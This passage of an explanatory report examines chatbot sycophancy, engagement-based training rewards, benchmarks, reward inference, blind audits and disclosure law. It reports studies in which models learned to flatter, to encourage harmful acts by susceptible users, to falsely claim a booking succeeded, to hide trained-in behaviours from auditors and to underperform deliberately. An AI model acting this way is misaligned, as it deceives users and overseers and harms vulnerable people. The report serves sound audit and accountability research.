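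Raters like company B's are quite plausible. Shapira and colleagues cite a finding by Sharma and colleagues that people are more likely to prefer a response that matches the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. Shapira's team then tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several new answers, increasing the number of candidates made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

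Checking that raters agree with one another doesn't solve this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias and so agree on the biased choice.

The example illustrates a general result. According to *Learning from Failures* (2025), infinitely many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a precise version, which Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002. Even someone who knows exactly how an agent behaves can recover its reward only up to an added amount that depends on the situation but not on the action. For a chatbot giving a single answer, adding 10 to the reward of every possible answer to a question would not change its behaviour.

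That ambiguity is harmless, since only the reward gaps between answers affect training. But the theorem assumes that the observer knows the rest of the set-up, and outsiders don't. They can't distinguish a gap of 0.3 with a β of 10 from a gap of 3 with a β of 1, because both have the same effect. Even if they learned the exact total reward, they couldn't work out which signals went into it, because many combinations of signals and weights give the same total.

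Outsiders usually don't know the starting model either. A chatbot that flatters 83% of the time might have learned to do so from examples it imitated, before any reward training. Nie and colleagues showed that a habit can also grow during training without a reward for it. They removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, yet the average number per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the model copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

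This is why it helps to measure a model at several points in its training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports sycophancy rates for every released checkpoint (saved intermediate model) of three training pipelines. Outside researchers can do this only when developers release their checkpoints. Even then, flattery is hard to score at the earliest stage, because a model that has only learned to predict text often gives rambling or broken answers.

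A chatbot's behaviour can still offer clues about its training rewards. Saying goodbye a lot and rarely asking clarifying questions would fit what Meta saw in models that learned from hearts and thumbs. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when users rate answers to their own questions, as with thumbs ratings, partly because the rater then has the same misconceptions as the asker. They haven't tested this, and training on paid raters' judgments could produce any of these habits too.

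### What sycophancy benchmarks measure

A statement like "we reduced sycophancy" is about behaviour, so outsiders can test it without knowing the rewards. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a widely used benchmark, defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's self-image and compares chatbots with people who answered the same requests for advice. The eight models in the original study protected the user's self-image far more often than people did, and used indirect language in 87% of their answers.

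*Don't Blame The Preferences* uses a version of the benchmark with 3,027 advice questions, 3,777 statements that contain an assumption, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum judged the writer to be at fault in all 2,000 posts. A language model judges whether each answer to a question or post validates the user's feelings, hedges its advice or accepts the user's framing of the problem. A separate test presents the same conflict from each side, to detect chatbots that side with whoever is asking.

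The two-sided test is more convincing, because consoling someone isn't the same as misleading them. *FIGS* (2026), a newer benchmark for longer conversations, criticises *ELEPHANT* for counting warmth as sycophancy. In one *FIGS* experiment, a model wrote replies that minimised all three *ELEPHANT* scores. These cold replies passed *ELEPHANT*, but most failed a separate *FIGS* test of whether a reply gives an appropriate amount of validation. A company could therefore lower its *ELEPHANT* scores by making its chatbot colder, without making the chatbot's judgement more independent.

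Other benchmarks test different things under the same name. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes one that counts how many rounds of pushback it takes before a model gives in, and another that checks whether a model accepts a false premise in a mathematical proof. Each benchmark also fixes details that can affect the score, such as the number of turns and the wording of the pushback. A model might improve on one benchmark and get worse on another.

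Companies' chatbots can be compared, with some caution. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest sycophancy score of the models tested. GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 had the highest, each averaging above 4.30 on the five-level scale, and GPT 5.4 was in between. The models tended to give more validation in personal conflicts than in problems at work, so a benchmark built mostly from office questions would make them look less sycophantic.

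To test a claimed reduction, researchers have to compare an old version with a new one under the same conditions. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of three generations of Google's Gemini models, shows how easily such a comparison can go wrong. A Gemini model judged the answers, and a model from DeepSeek, a rival developer, also judged them as a check. The Gemini judge was stricter than the DeepSeek one, but the difference seemed to shrink for the newest generation, which looked like bias toward similar models. The auditors later found that they had mixed in answers collected at a different time. Within a single batch, the difference was about half a point for all three generations.

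Sample size also limits how small a change researchers can detect. If they run 1,000 posts through each version and the rates are near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 percentage points. They could detect a fall from 60% to 45% but not one from 60% to 58%. Using the same posts for both versions may narrow the margin.

Even a well-run test may not measure the chatbot that people use. Researchers usually send prompts through a company's API because it is quicker, but the app can add standing instructions or memory. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the API and the app, using 1,000 posts and 1,000 two-sided conflicts, and reports that sycophancy differs between them. Companies also retire old models, so outsiders can't check whether a new version is better unless someone tested the previous one before it was retired.

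### Models that single out susceptible users

Benchmarks typically report averages, which can hide harm to a few people. Williams and colleagues showed in 2024 how training on user feedback might produce such harm. They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing. Some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, and others rewarded it for sound advice.

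When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while it behaved properly with nearly everyone else. The descriptions implied that these users were gullible or dependent on the therapist, but the result held when the researchers used descriptions without that hint.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this model and the one before training, as one would expect from the arithmetic. If a chatbot gives sycophantic answers to 10% of ordinary users and to all of the susceptible 2%, its overall rate is 11.8% rather than 10%. A benchmark of 1,000 prompts has a margin of error of about 1.9 points, so the increase would be hard to distinguish from chance even if 20 of the prompts came from susceptible users, and most benchmarks probably include none.

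The attempted fixes were not very encouraging. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the benchmark scores. In a separate setting, the chatbot had to book a ticket with a faulty tool and learned to lie that the booking had worked. When the researchers filtered out harmful conversations before training, it stopped lying and began talking people out of booking instead.

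The experiment used simulated users and a small model, so it shows that targeting can happen, but not how often. Later work with real users supports parts of the mechanism. Nie and colleagues found that the balance of positive and negative reactions varied a lot between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images. A reward model could therefore score well by recognising the kind of conversation instead of judging the reply. Nie and colleagues don't report whether the chatbot treated susceptible people differently.

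Testing for the behaviour would require conversations like those in the training data. Williams and colleagues note that only the developer can run such a test, because outsiders don't have those conversations and other prompts may lack the cues that set off the behaviour.

### Inferring a reward from a model's answers

Some researchers try to work backwards from a model's answers to a reward that would explain them, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The training formula above shows the basic idea. In the example of companies A and B, training raised the flattering answer from 20% to 83% and cut the candid one from 80% to 17%. Taking logarithms of the two changes gives

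ln(0.83 / 0.20) − ln(0.17 / 0.80) ≈ 3

This equals β times the gap in reward, or 10 × 0.3. An outsider who saw both models could learn that training favoured flattery and by how much overall, but couldn't separate the reward from β or tell company A from company B.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried this on models they had trained to avoid toxic language. The rewards they recovered predicted human preferences with up to 85% accuracy. But the models had only 70 million and 410 million parameters, tiny for a chatbot, and toxicity is easier to recognise than flattery.

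Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) report a stronger result in *IR³*. They mix one answer from the trained model with several from the starting model, and train a network to pick out the trained model's answer. They use the network's scores as the inferred reward. In tests where the researchers knew the true reward, the inferred reward had a correlation of at least 0.89 with it. New models trained on the inferred reward did about as well as the originals in head-to-head comparisons.

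*IR³* needs many answers from the model before and after training, but not the company's training logs. Companies like OpenAI don't normally offer the "before" model to the public, though two successive public versions might be a usable substitute. Comparing GPT-4o before and after the April 2025 update, for example, might have shown that something in the update favoured flattery, but it couldn't have shown that thumbs ratings were responsible, especially as OpenAI had changed several things at once.

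Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can produce the same model, and aim only to find one that explains the change in behaviour. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives a range of possible rewards, narrows it as more evidence comes in, and flags prompts on which the inferred reward shouldn't be trusted. An audit that reports this uncertainty is more honest than one that gives a single set of scores, but more evidence of the same kind still couldn't show whether the original scores came from users or paid raters.

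### Blind audits of models with hidden behaviour

Benchmarks are of limited use to an outsider who doesn't know what to look for. Researchers have studied this problem with blind audits, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another tries to find it. In a 2025 audit by Anthropic researchers and others, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in its reward. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) also describes another 2025 audit, in which auditors who could only query the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

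Four teams are too few to compare kinds of access, and a team can't repeat an audit once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or deferring to them when they were wrong, and was further trained not to admit it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about the behaviour each time. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right, a generous standard.

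| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, including setting the model's instructions | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that starts the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model continue raw text | 58.0% |

Tools that read or altered the model's internal workings did worse than these helpers. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models trained harder not to confess, partly because the agent followed false leads from noisy results. Across all tools, the average success rate on the hardest group of models was only 22.2%.

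These results don't mean that outsiders need only a chat window. Having a model write a user's message or continue raw text requires control over the input format, which chat apps don't give. The agent was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might make better use of the internal tools. None of the tools gave access to the training data or a record of rewards, so the benchmark didn't test how much those would help.

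The agent reliably found models that flattered everyone, because they did so in ordinary conversation. It was much worse at finding models that deferred to users who were wrong. With chat alone, it identified them in 17 of 64 runs, compared with 41 of 64 when it could also read transcripts from an automated tool that holds longer test conversations.

One hidden behaviour resembled the targeting that Williams and colleagues had found. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this when it could only chat with the model. When it made two versions of the model write users' messages, the imagined users often claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with one version and 14 of 16 with the other. A similar method might reveal which users a commercial chatbot treats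 differently, if its developer allowed that kind of access.

Even a successful audit of this kind doesn't show what caused the behaviour it finds. Sheshadri and colleagues trained habits into their models mostly through examples and documents to imitate, and used no reward model for flattery, so an auditor who found the flattery and blamed a thumbs-up reward would have been wrong.

### Which claims each kind of access can test

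The two claims that companies would most like the public to believe need very different evidence.

| What outsiders can use | "We reduced sycophancy" | "We do not train on engagement" |
|---|---|---|
| The chat app | They can measure the current version and compare it with earlier measurements, if any exist | They can't test it |
| An API with the old and new versions | They can compare both on the same prompts, but may miss effects of the app and harm to small groups | They may find habits that fit an engagement reward, but not their cause |
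| The trained model and its starting model | They can also search for hidden behaviour | They can infer what training favoured, but not where the scores came from |
| Training data, reward code and launch records | They can test conversations like those used in training, including ones with susceptible users | They can test it, if the company says what it means by "train" and "engagement" |

The definitions in the last cell matter a great deal. After its twelfth version failed, Meta kept predicted user behaviour out of the direct reward for its characters. It could have said, truthfully in a narrow sense, that it no longer used thumbs-up ratings or continued chats as rewards in reinforcement learning. But annotators still ranked replies by how engaging they were, and Meta still used predictions of continued chatting to help choose examples for imitation and judged new versions by engagement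 in A/B tests. Meta is open about all this, but a less candid company could make only the narrow statement.

A company's claim that it doesn't train on thumbs ratings is also harder to verify than a claim that it does. One training file that uses the ratings is enough to show that the company trains on them, but a file without them proves little, since the ratings could have entered at another stage. To confirm that the company doesn't use them, an inspector would need records of every stage that shaped the model, including any in which an older model trained on user feedback wrote or judged the training examples.

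## Disclosure duties and the contents of a checkable reward disclosure

Except in open projects such as Ai2's, developers don't publish most of the records an inspector would need. Some laws now let regulators or approved researchers request these kinds of records. Disclosure duties for social media feeds are older and more specific than those for chatbots, but none of the laws below requires a company to publish how much weight it gives a signal.

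### What European law requires of feeds

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on services that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU. Article 27, which applies to online platforms of most sizes, requires a platform to set out the "main parameters" of its recommender system in its terms and conditions. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, these include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. An article in Verfassungsblog (2023) called this "some progress".

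A platform can probably satisfy that wording without publishing a number. Facebook could have written in 2018 that an emoji reaction counts for more than a like because it takes more effort, without saying how much more. Meta's system cards have the same weakness.

According to legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, very large services must assess the risks of their design and algorithms at least once a year and pay for a yearly independent audit. They publish the results but may remove confidential information. Regulators can ask for more under Article 40, which requires these services to explain "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of their algorithms on request. In January 2025, the European Commission made a similar request, telling X to hand over internal documents about its recommender system and to preserve records of changes to it for the rest of the year.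 The law firm Freshfields cautions that such documentation is often hard to understand on its own.

Article 40 also lets outside researchers request data from platforms. A national regulator can approve researchers who belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the work, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. They must study risks to the EU public and publish their results free of charge. The company has 15 days to object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it must propose another way to provide suitable data, and the regulator decides. A 2025 regulation on this process lists A/B test results as an example of data researchers may request. If regulators grant such requests, researchers could see the kind of evidence that previously came out only through a leak. However, *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital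 Services Act* describes meetings in which platforms alluded to legal action against researchers and non-profits.

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches: X's paid blue checkmark deceived users, its public database of advertisements was unreliable, and its terms and procedures kept researchers from public data. None of these concerns the ranking formula, so X did not fix them by publishing its new feed code in January 2026. *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* (heise online) suggests that X may have published the code to get ahead of regulators, and the timing fits.

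In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for the advertising database and researcher access. X must carry it out within six months and then submit an independent audit. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the board of national regulators had considered the audit measures insufficient. Any scheme that relies on outside checks could face the same problem, because regulators can disagree about whether a check is good enough even when the company has agreed to it.

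Later cases have dealt more directly with ranking. In July 2026 the Commission objected to addictive features of Instagram and Facebook, including personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026). In November it reached a preliminary finding against TikTok. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more videos about sadness or body image to users who show interest in them. Both cases concern how a feed affects people and whether the company dealt with the risk, so the Commission can pursue them without any ranking weights becoming public.

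### Internal targets in US courts

American lawsuits have revealed the targets that executives set, which are not in Facebook's system cards or X's code. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google to pay $6 million to a young woman who had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). A judge later refused to overturn the verdict, Law360 reported.

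During that trial, the woman's lawyer showed a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg set a goal of raising time spent by 12% in 2016, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). The lawyer also produced a 2022 document of "milestones" for Instagram, which projected that average time on the platform would rise from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026, according to the television station KQ2. In a separate case in Oakland, state attorneys general introduced a 2016 email that named "teen time spent" as Instagram's overall goal, according to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*.

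In a deposition quoted by Fortune (2026), Zuckerberg said time spent had been a major goal but that the company had focused on other metrics since some point in 2017. In Los Angeles he called time spent a proxy for how Instagram was doing against competitors. The 2022 document doesn't contradict this outright, because a projection isn't necessarily a target, and a company can have a target without giving it a weight in the ranking formula. But managers who track time spent against milestones may well prefer ranking changes that raise it, even if the formula doesn't refer to time. OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent also leaves open whether time spent influences decisions in this indirect way.

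YouTube's best-known target, a billion hours of viewing a day, was public long before the trial. The company set it in 2012 and reached it in 2016.

Lawsuits are a slow way to learn about targets. The 2015 email took about ten years to become public. The Oakland trial was due to last through October but ended in less than ten days, when Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and to restrict teenagers' late-night access and daily use. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, note that the company admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement may protect teenagers better than a longer trial would have, but it meant that less evidence was presented in open court.

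### Which duties reach chatbots

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which puts it under the DSA's strictest rules. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with duties that include assessing risks to minors and to users' mental well-being, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

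It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT this covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation is based only on the 159.1 million ChatGPT users in the EU who use its search function. Most people know ChatGPT as a chat service that may not search the web, and sycophancy is mainly a problem in chat. The risk assessment must cover "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could qualify as one. If it does, OpenAI would find it hard to leave a reward that encourages flattery out of the assessment. But Article 27 applies to online platforms, so designation as a search engine doesn't in itself oblige OpenAI to publish any main parameters.

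A chatbot can also come under the DSA as part of a designated platform. The Commission is investigating Grok on X, where users had the chatbot produce sexualised images of real people, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treats the case as a test of whether the existing rules on risk can work. The case concerns harmful images, and nothing about it suggests xAI will have to publish Grok's training rewards.

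Annex XI of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training methods and main design choices, including "what the model is designed to optimise for". They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, but the public and companies that build products on the model don't get it. Developers do have to publish a summary of their training content, and the Commission's template for it asks whether they trained on users' interactions with the model. A developer could truthfully answer "yes" whether it used thumbs ratings as a reward or chats as examples to imitate.

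Even regulators may receive less than Annex XI seems to require. The EU's voluntary code of practice includes a documentation form on which developers give a general description of the training process. In the sample answer, the developer trained the model on a dataset of human preferences to make it more useful. OpenAI could have given that answer for GPT-4o both before and after the April 2025 update. The AI Office can ask follow-up questions, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, so how much regulators learn will depend heavily on what they think to ask.

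In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the developer of Character.AI, to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how the companies make money from engagement and how they test for harm, especially to children. The answers could reveal launch metrics and perhaps training rewards, but they go to the agency rather than the public. An earlier FTC study of social media companies began with similar orders in December 2020 and produced a public report in September 2024.

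State laws mostly cover matters other than training rewards. California's companion chatbot law, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to tell users that they are talking to software and to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. An earlier draft also required companies to take steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use, but legislators dropped that requirement. New York has a similar law. Two other California laws require developers to publish a summary of their training data and, for the largest models, their plans for preventing catastrophes. None of these four laws requires a company to disclose which reward signals it uses or how heavily it weights them.

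### What a reward disclosure should contain

A company could publish the record below without waiting for a law. All the entries are invented and concern one signal, thumbs ratings.

| Item | Example entry | Who could check it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal and whose feedback | Ratings of 6 million answers by 2% of users, all adults | An inspector with the training data | Staff time to trace data from older models |
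| Weight and scale | 0.2, on a score from 0 to 1 | An inspector with the reward code | Almost none |
| Training stage | Last 400 of 1,700 steps, on advice questions | An inspector with the training logs | Almost none |
| Launch metrics | Thumbs ratings and weekly return rate; a sycophancy test can block launch | An inspector with the launch records | Legal review |
| Results without the signal | Sycophancy rate of 14%, against 22% with it | Researchers who can query both versions | Another training run |
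| Dated change log | 14 May: weight cut from 0.3 to 0.2 | Researchers, in part, by testing each version | Keeping old versions available |
| Outside check | Inspector reran 10 of 170 segments of the run | Anyone can read the signed report | Storage, computing and inspectors' fees |

In the first item, a company has to state whose feedback it uses, because thumbs ratings could have the same bias as the surveys that Google's researchers studied, which satisfied people were more likely to answer. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay on Twitter's code, Narayanan writes that training data matters much more than code, because two models trained on the same data by different methods tend to behave more alike than two trained on different data by the same method. The company also has to disclose indirect feedback. If an older model learned from thumbs ratings and then judged answers for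 the new one, calling the new signal "AI feedback" would leave out that it came partly from those ratings.

Facebook said a reaction would count "a little more" than a like when it counted five times as much, so the second item needs a number. The number in turn needs a scale. A rough measure of how much a signal does to separate good answers from bad ones is

contribution of signal j = λⱼ × sⱼ

where λⱼ is the weight and sⱼ is the typical spread of that signal's scores among answers to the same prompt. Suppose a company gives quality a weight of 0.9 and approval a weight of 0.1. If quality scores typically vary by 0.1 and approval, scored from 0 to 10, varies by 1.5, the contributions are 0.09 and 0.15. The signal with "only 10%" of the weight then has more influence on most comparisons between answers. The measure is less reliable when signals overlap or when training rescales each one,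 so the company should also name its training method and the strength of any penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The third item covers when a signal applies and any rules that limit it. For example, Facebook halved the scores of some civic posts, but this rule wasn't part of its list of points. A chatbot's preference reward might likewise apply only when an answer passes a safety threshold, or only near the end of training.

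Developers mainly need to disclose which launch metrics take priority when they conflict. Stepanov's memo about Facebook is a good example because it describes a change that Zuckerberg would not launch if it reduced meaningful social interactions too much. Readers could not have learned from a list of launch metrics that OpenAI would give the A/B test more weight than testers' doubts about its April 2025 update. A useful entry would include a rule such as not launching an update whose sycophancy rate is above a stated limit, however much it increases return visits.

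Facebook's test of setting the angry reaction's weight to zero is the best argument for the fifth item. To repeat it for a chatbot, the developer would return to the model saved before the reward was introduced, retrain it on the same prompts with that reward's weight at zero, and give both versions the same tests. DeepSeek put the training of R1 from an existing base model at about 41,000 GPU hours, or $82,000 at rental prices. Larger developers may spend far more, but rerunning only the stage that uses the reward would cost less than a full run. Testing a small model would cost even less, though the result may not hold for the large one.

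One such test can mislead because training includes some randomness, so the developer should run each version more than once. Signals can also interact, as OpenAI believed its April changes had, and removing one signal at a time could miss the resulting problem. Testing every combination of four changes would take 2⁴ = 16 training runs, so a company would have to pick the combinations that seem riskiest.

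A change log takes little work to write, and the lack of one has been a serious problem with feeds. Twitter's published weights went stale within months, and Meta's emergency measures during the 2020 election altered the control group's feed in an academic study of Facebook. X's later updates show that a company can publish changes to its weights as it makes them. A chatbot's log should give the date of each new model and each change to its standing instructions. The developer should also keep retired models available, perhaps for a year, for researchers to test the logged changes, though this would cost more than keeping the log.

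### Gaming, privacy, trade secrets and misreading

Companies object that people will exploit anything they disclose. This is a real problem for feeds, because someone who knows that the ranking favors posts that get many replies can write posts to provoke them. Narayanan argues that platforms can detect gaming and make their ranking more resistant to it, although he concedes that this would be harder for Twitter after it let so many engineers go.

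The objection is weaker for the weights in a chatbot's training reward. The public can use a model only after it has been trained with those weights, so nobody can change the finished model by exploiting them. People could still try to influence the next one. A company might organise thousands of thumbs-up ratings for answers that recommend its product. But it could try that as soon as it knew that ratings count, which OpenAI has already disclosed, and knowing the exact weight would help it only a little. Developers have good reason to keep some things secret, such as their methods for spotting fake ratings and the questions in their safety tests. If a model trained on the test questions, its scores would be a poor measure of its safety.

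The privacy objection applies to conversations but not to weights, training stages or overall results. It may also apply to a reward model trained on conversations, since a model can memorise parts of its training data. In the entry on whose feedback a company used, a breakdown by country and age could identify people in very small groups, so the company can combine those groups. Inspectors can read the conversations under rules like those for approved researchers in Article 40 of the DSA (Prighter's copy).

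Trade secrecy is the hardest objection to dismiss, because the order of training stages, the choice of prompts and the design of the rewards can take years to get right. The weights are probably less useful to a rival. A weight of 0.2 is specific to one company's reward model and its scale, so a rival without that model can't do much with the number. Meta's researchers published the weights in their heart experiment, and X has published its ranking weights. Companies could reasonably publish the signals, weights, stages and results, and show the prompts and reward code only to inspectors. Some companies would still lose something, especially if their competitors disclosed nothing, which is an argument for a common rule.

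The public will misread some numbers, as people did with the 468 likes on X. But leaving numbers hard to find doesn't prevent misreading. In 2023, a wrong list of Twitter's weights spread while the real table was in a separate repository. Results are harder to misunderstand than weights. Most readers learn more from "Removing this signal cut sycophancy from 22% to 14%" than from "λ = 0.2", and a company that publishes both gives journalists less reason to do the arithmetic themselves.

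### Inspection under confidentiality

Inspectors could confidentially verify the parts of a record that a company won't publish. The AI Act already provides one legal route, since the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do the work and request access to source code. Experience with social media feeds suggests two difficulties.

The first problem is the amount of material. TikTok agreed to let the American software company Oracle review its source code in closed facilities. In a 2024 court filing, the US government said the code had two billion lines and Oracle expected a review to take three years. A platform changes its code many times in three years. X's promised inspection of its running system would face a similar problem if the inspectors tried to read everything.

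The second is independence. Michael Wagner, the outside observer of the 2020 election study at Facebook, titled his assessment "Independence by permission". Meta's staff handled the raw data, and the academics relied on them to know what to ask for. Bagchi and colleagues later showed how much an unreported change could matter. An inspector of chatbot training should therefore be able to choose what to examine and answer to a regulator or another body that the company can't dismiss.

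Inspectors can check random samples of a training run instead of reading everything. During training, the developer saves the model every ten steps, along with the answers it wrote, their scores and the random numbers used. The developer immediately publishes a hash of each saved file, which is a short code computed from the file. Changing even one digit of the file gives a different code, so the developer can't replace the file later without detection. After training, the inspector picks some of the ten-step segments at random, reruns them with the disclosed rewards and compares each result with the model saved at the end of that segment.

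Suppose the run has 1,700 steps, or 170 segments, and the developer secretly used a thumbs reward in the last 400 steps. That affects 40 segments. If the inspector reruns ten, the chance that at least one is affected is

1 − (130/170 × 129/169 × … × 121/161) ≈ 94%

Rerunning ten segments takes about 6% of the original computing time. For a model with 100 billion parameters, each saved copy might take up 1.2 terabytes, so all 170 copies would need about 200 terabytes. Storing them costs thousands of dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices, which is very little compared with the cost of training a model of that size.

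The method is much worse at finding a reward that was used briefly. If the developer used it for only 20 steps, the chance of catching it falls to about 11%. Reruns on different hardware also give slightly different numbers, so the inspector has to decide how large a difference to allow. The sample covers only this run, so a starting model that had already learned from thumbs ratings would pass. Inspectors would have to examine earlier stages too, or the company would have to say where its record begins.

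Even then, the inspector would have to confirm that the inspected model is the one answering users, by comparing the hash of the final file with the hash of the file on the company's servers, and repeat the comparison after each update. Inspection would still be a more reliable way to verify a statement about rewards than searching the model's answers for signs of them, because auditors often miss hidden objectives.

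### Cryptographic proof

Cryptography offers a way to check a computation without showing anyone the secret parts. The company first publishes a commitment, which works like a hash but with a random number mixed in so that nobody can guess the contents. It then publishes a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of data that convinces a reader that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For a feed, the statement would be roughly:

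"We know a model w that matches our published commitment, and running w on input x gives the score s."

In 2023 the computer scientist Daniel Kang and colleagues proposed using such proofs for Twitter's ranking. Twitter would commit to its model and later prove that a given ranking came from it, so users could verify this without seeing the model. The proposal addressed a gap in the code release, which gave readers no way to tell whether Twitter was running what it had published. Twitter's ranking model was also fairly small, at about 48 million parameters.

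A proof of this kind could have shown that the model produced a score from certain inputs, but not that the inputs were true or that no filter removed the post afterwards, unless the company had also committed to the inputs and the filtering. It also would not have shown whether the ranking was good for users.

Proofs about chatbots' answers are slower but now possible. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang report proving one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. That is far too slow to prove every answer, but an inspector could request proofs for a random sample to check that the company is serving the model it committed to.

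Proving how a company trained a model is much harder, because the proof has to cover every step. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues did this for simple recommender systems and image classifiers in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024). Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for an image model with 10 million parameters, in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024).

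A chatbot model with 100 billion parameters is 10,000 times as large. If the time grew only in proportion to size, one step would take 150,000 minutes, or about 104 days, and 1,700 steps would take around 485 years. Many machines could share the work, and newer methods may be much faster. But this rough calculation leaves out the longer inputs, the larger batches and the answers that the model writes during reinforcement learning, all of which add time. Random checks by an inspector look far more practical for now.

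Even a complete proof would not show what a reward model measures. It could show that the company used a reward model called "quality" with a weight of 0.8, and that nothing else affected the score. But the proof would be just as valid if the company had trained that model to predict which answers bring users back the next day. Someone would have to look at the data behind the model to find out what "quality" meant.

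Companies could publish cryptographic commitments to their training records now, even without the proofs. Computing the commitments takes almost no computation, and publishing them reveals nothing about the records' contents. If a regulator or court asked for the records of a 2026 training run years later, it could check whether the company had altered them since publishing the commitments.
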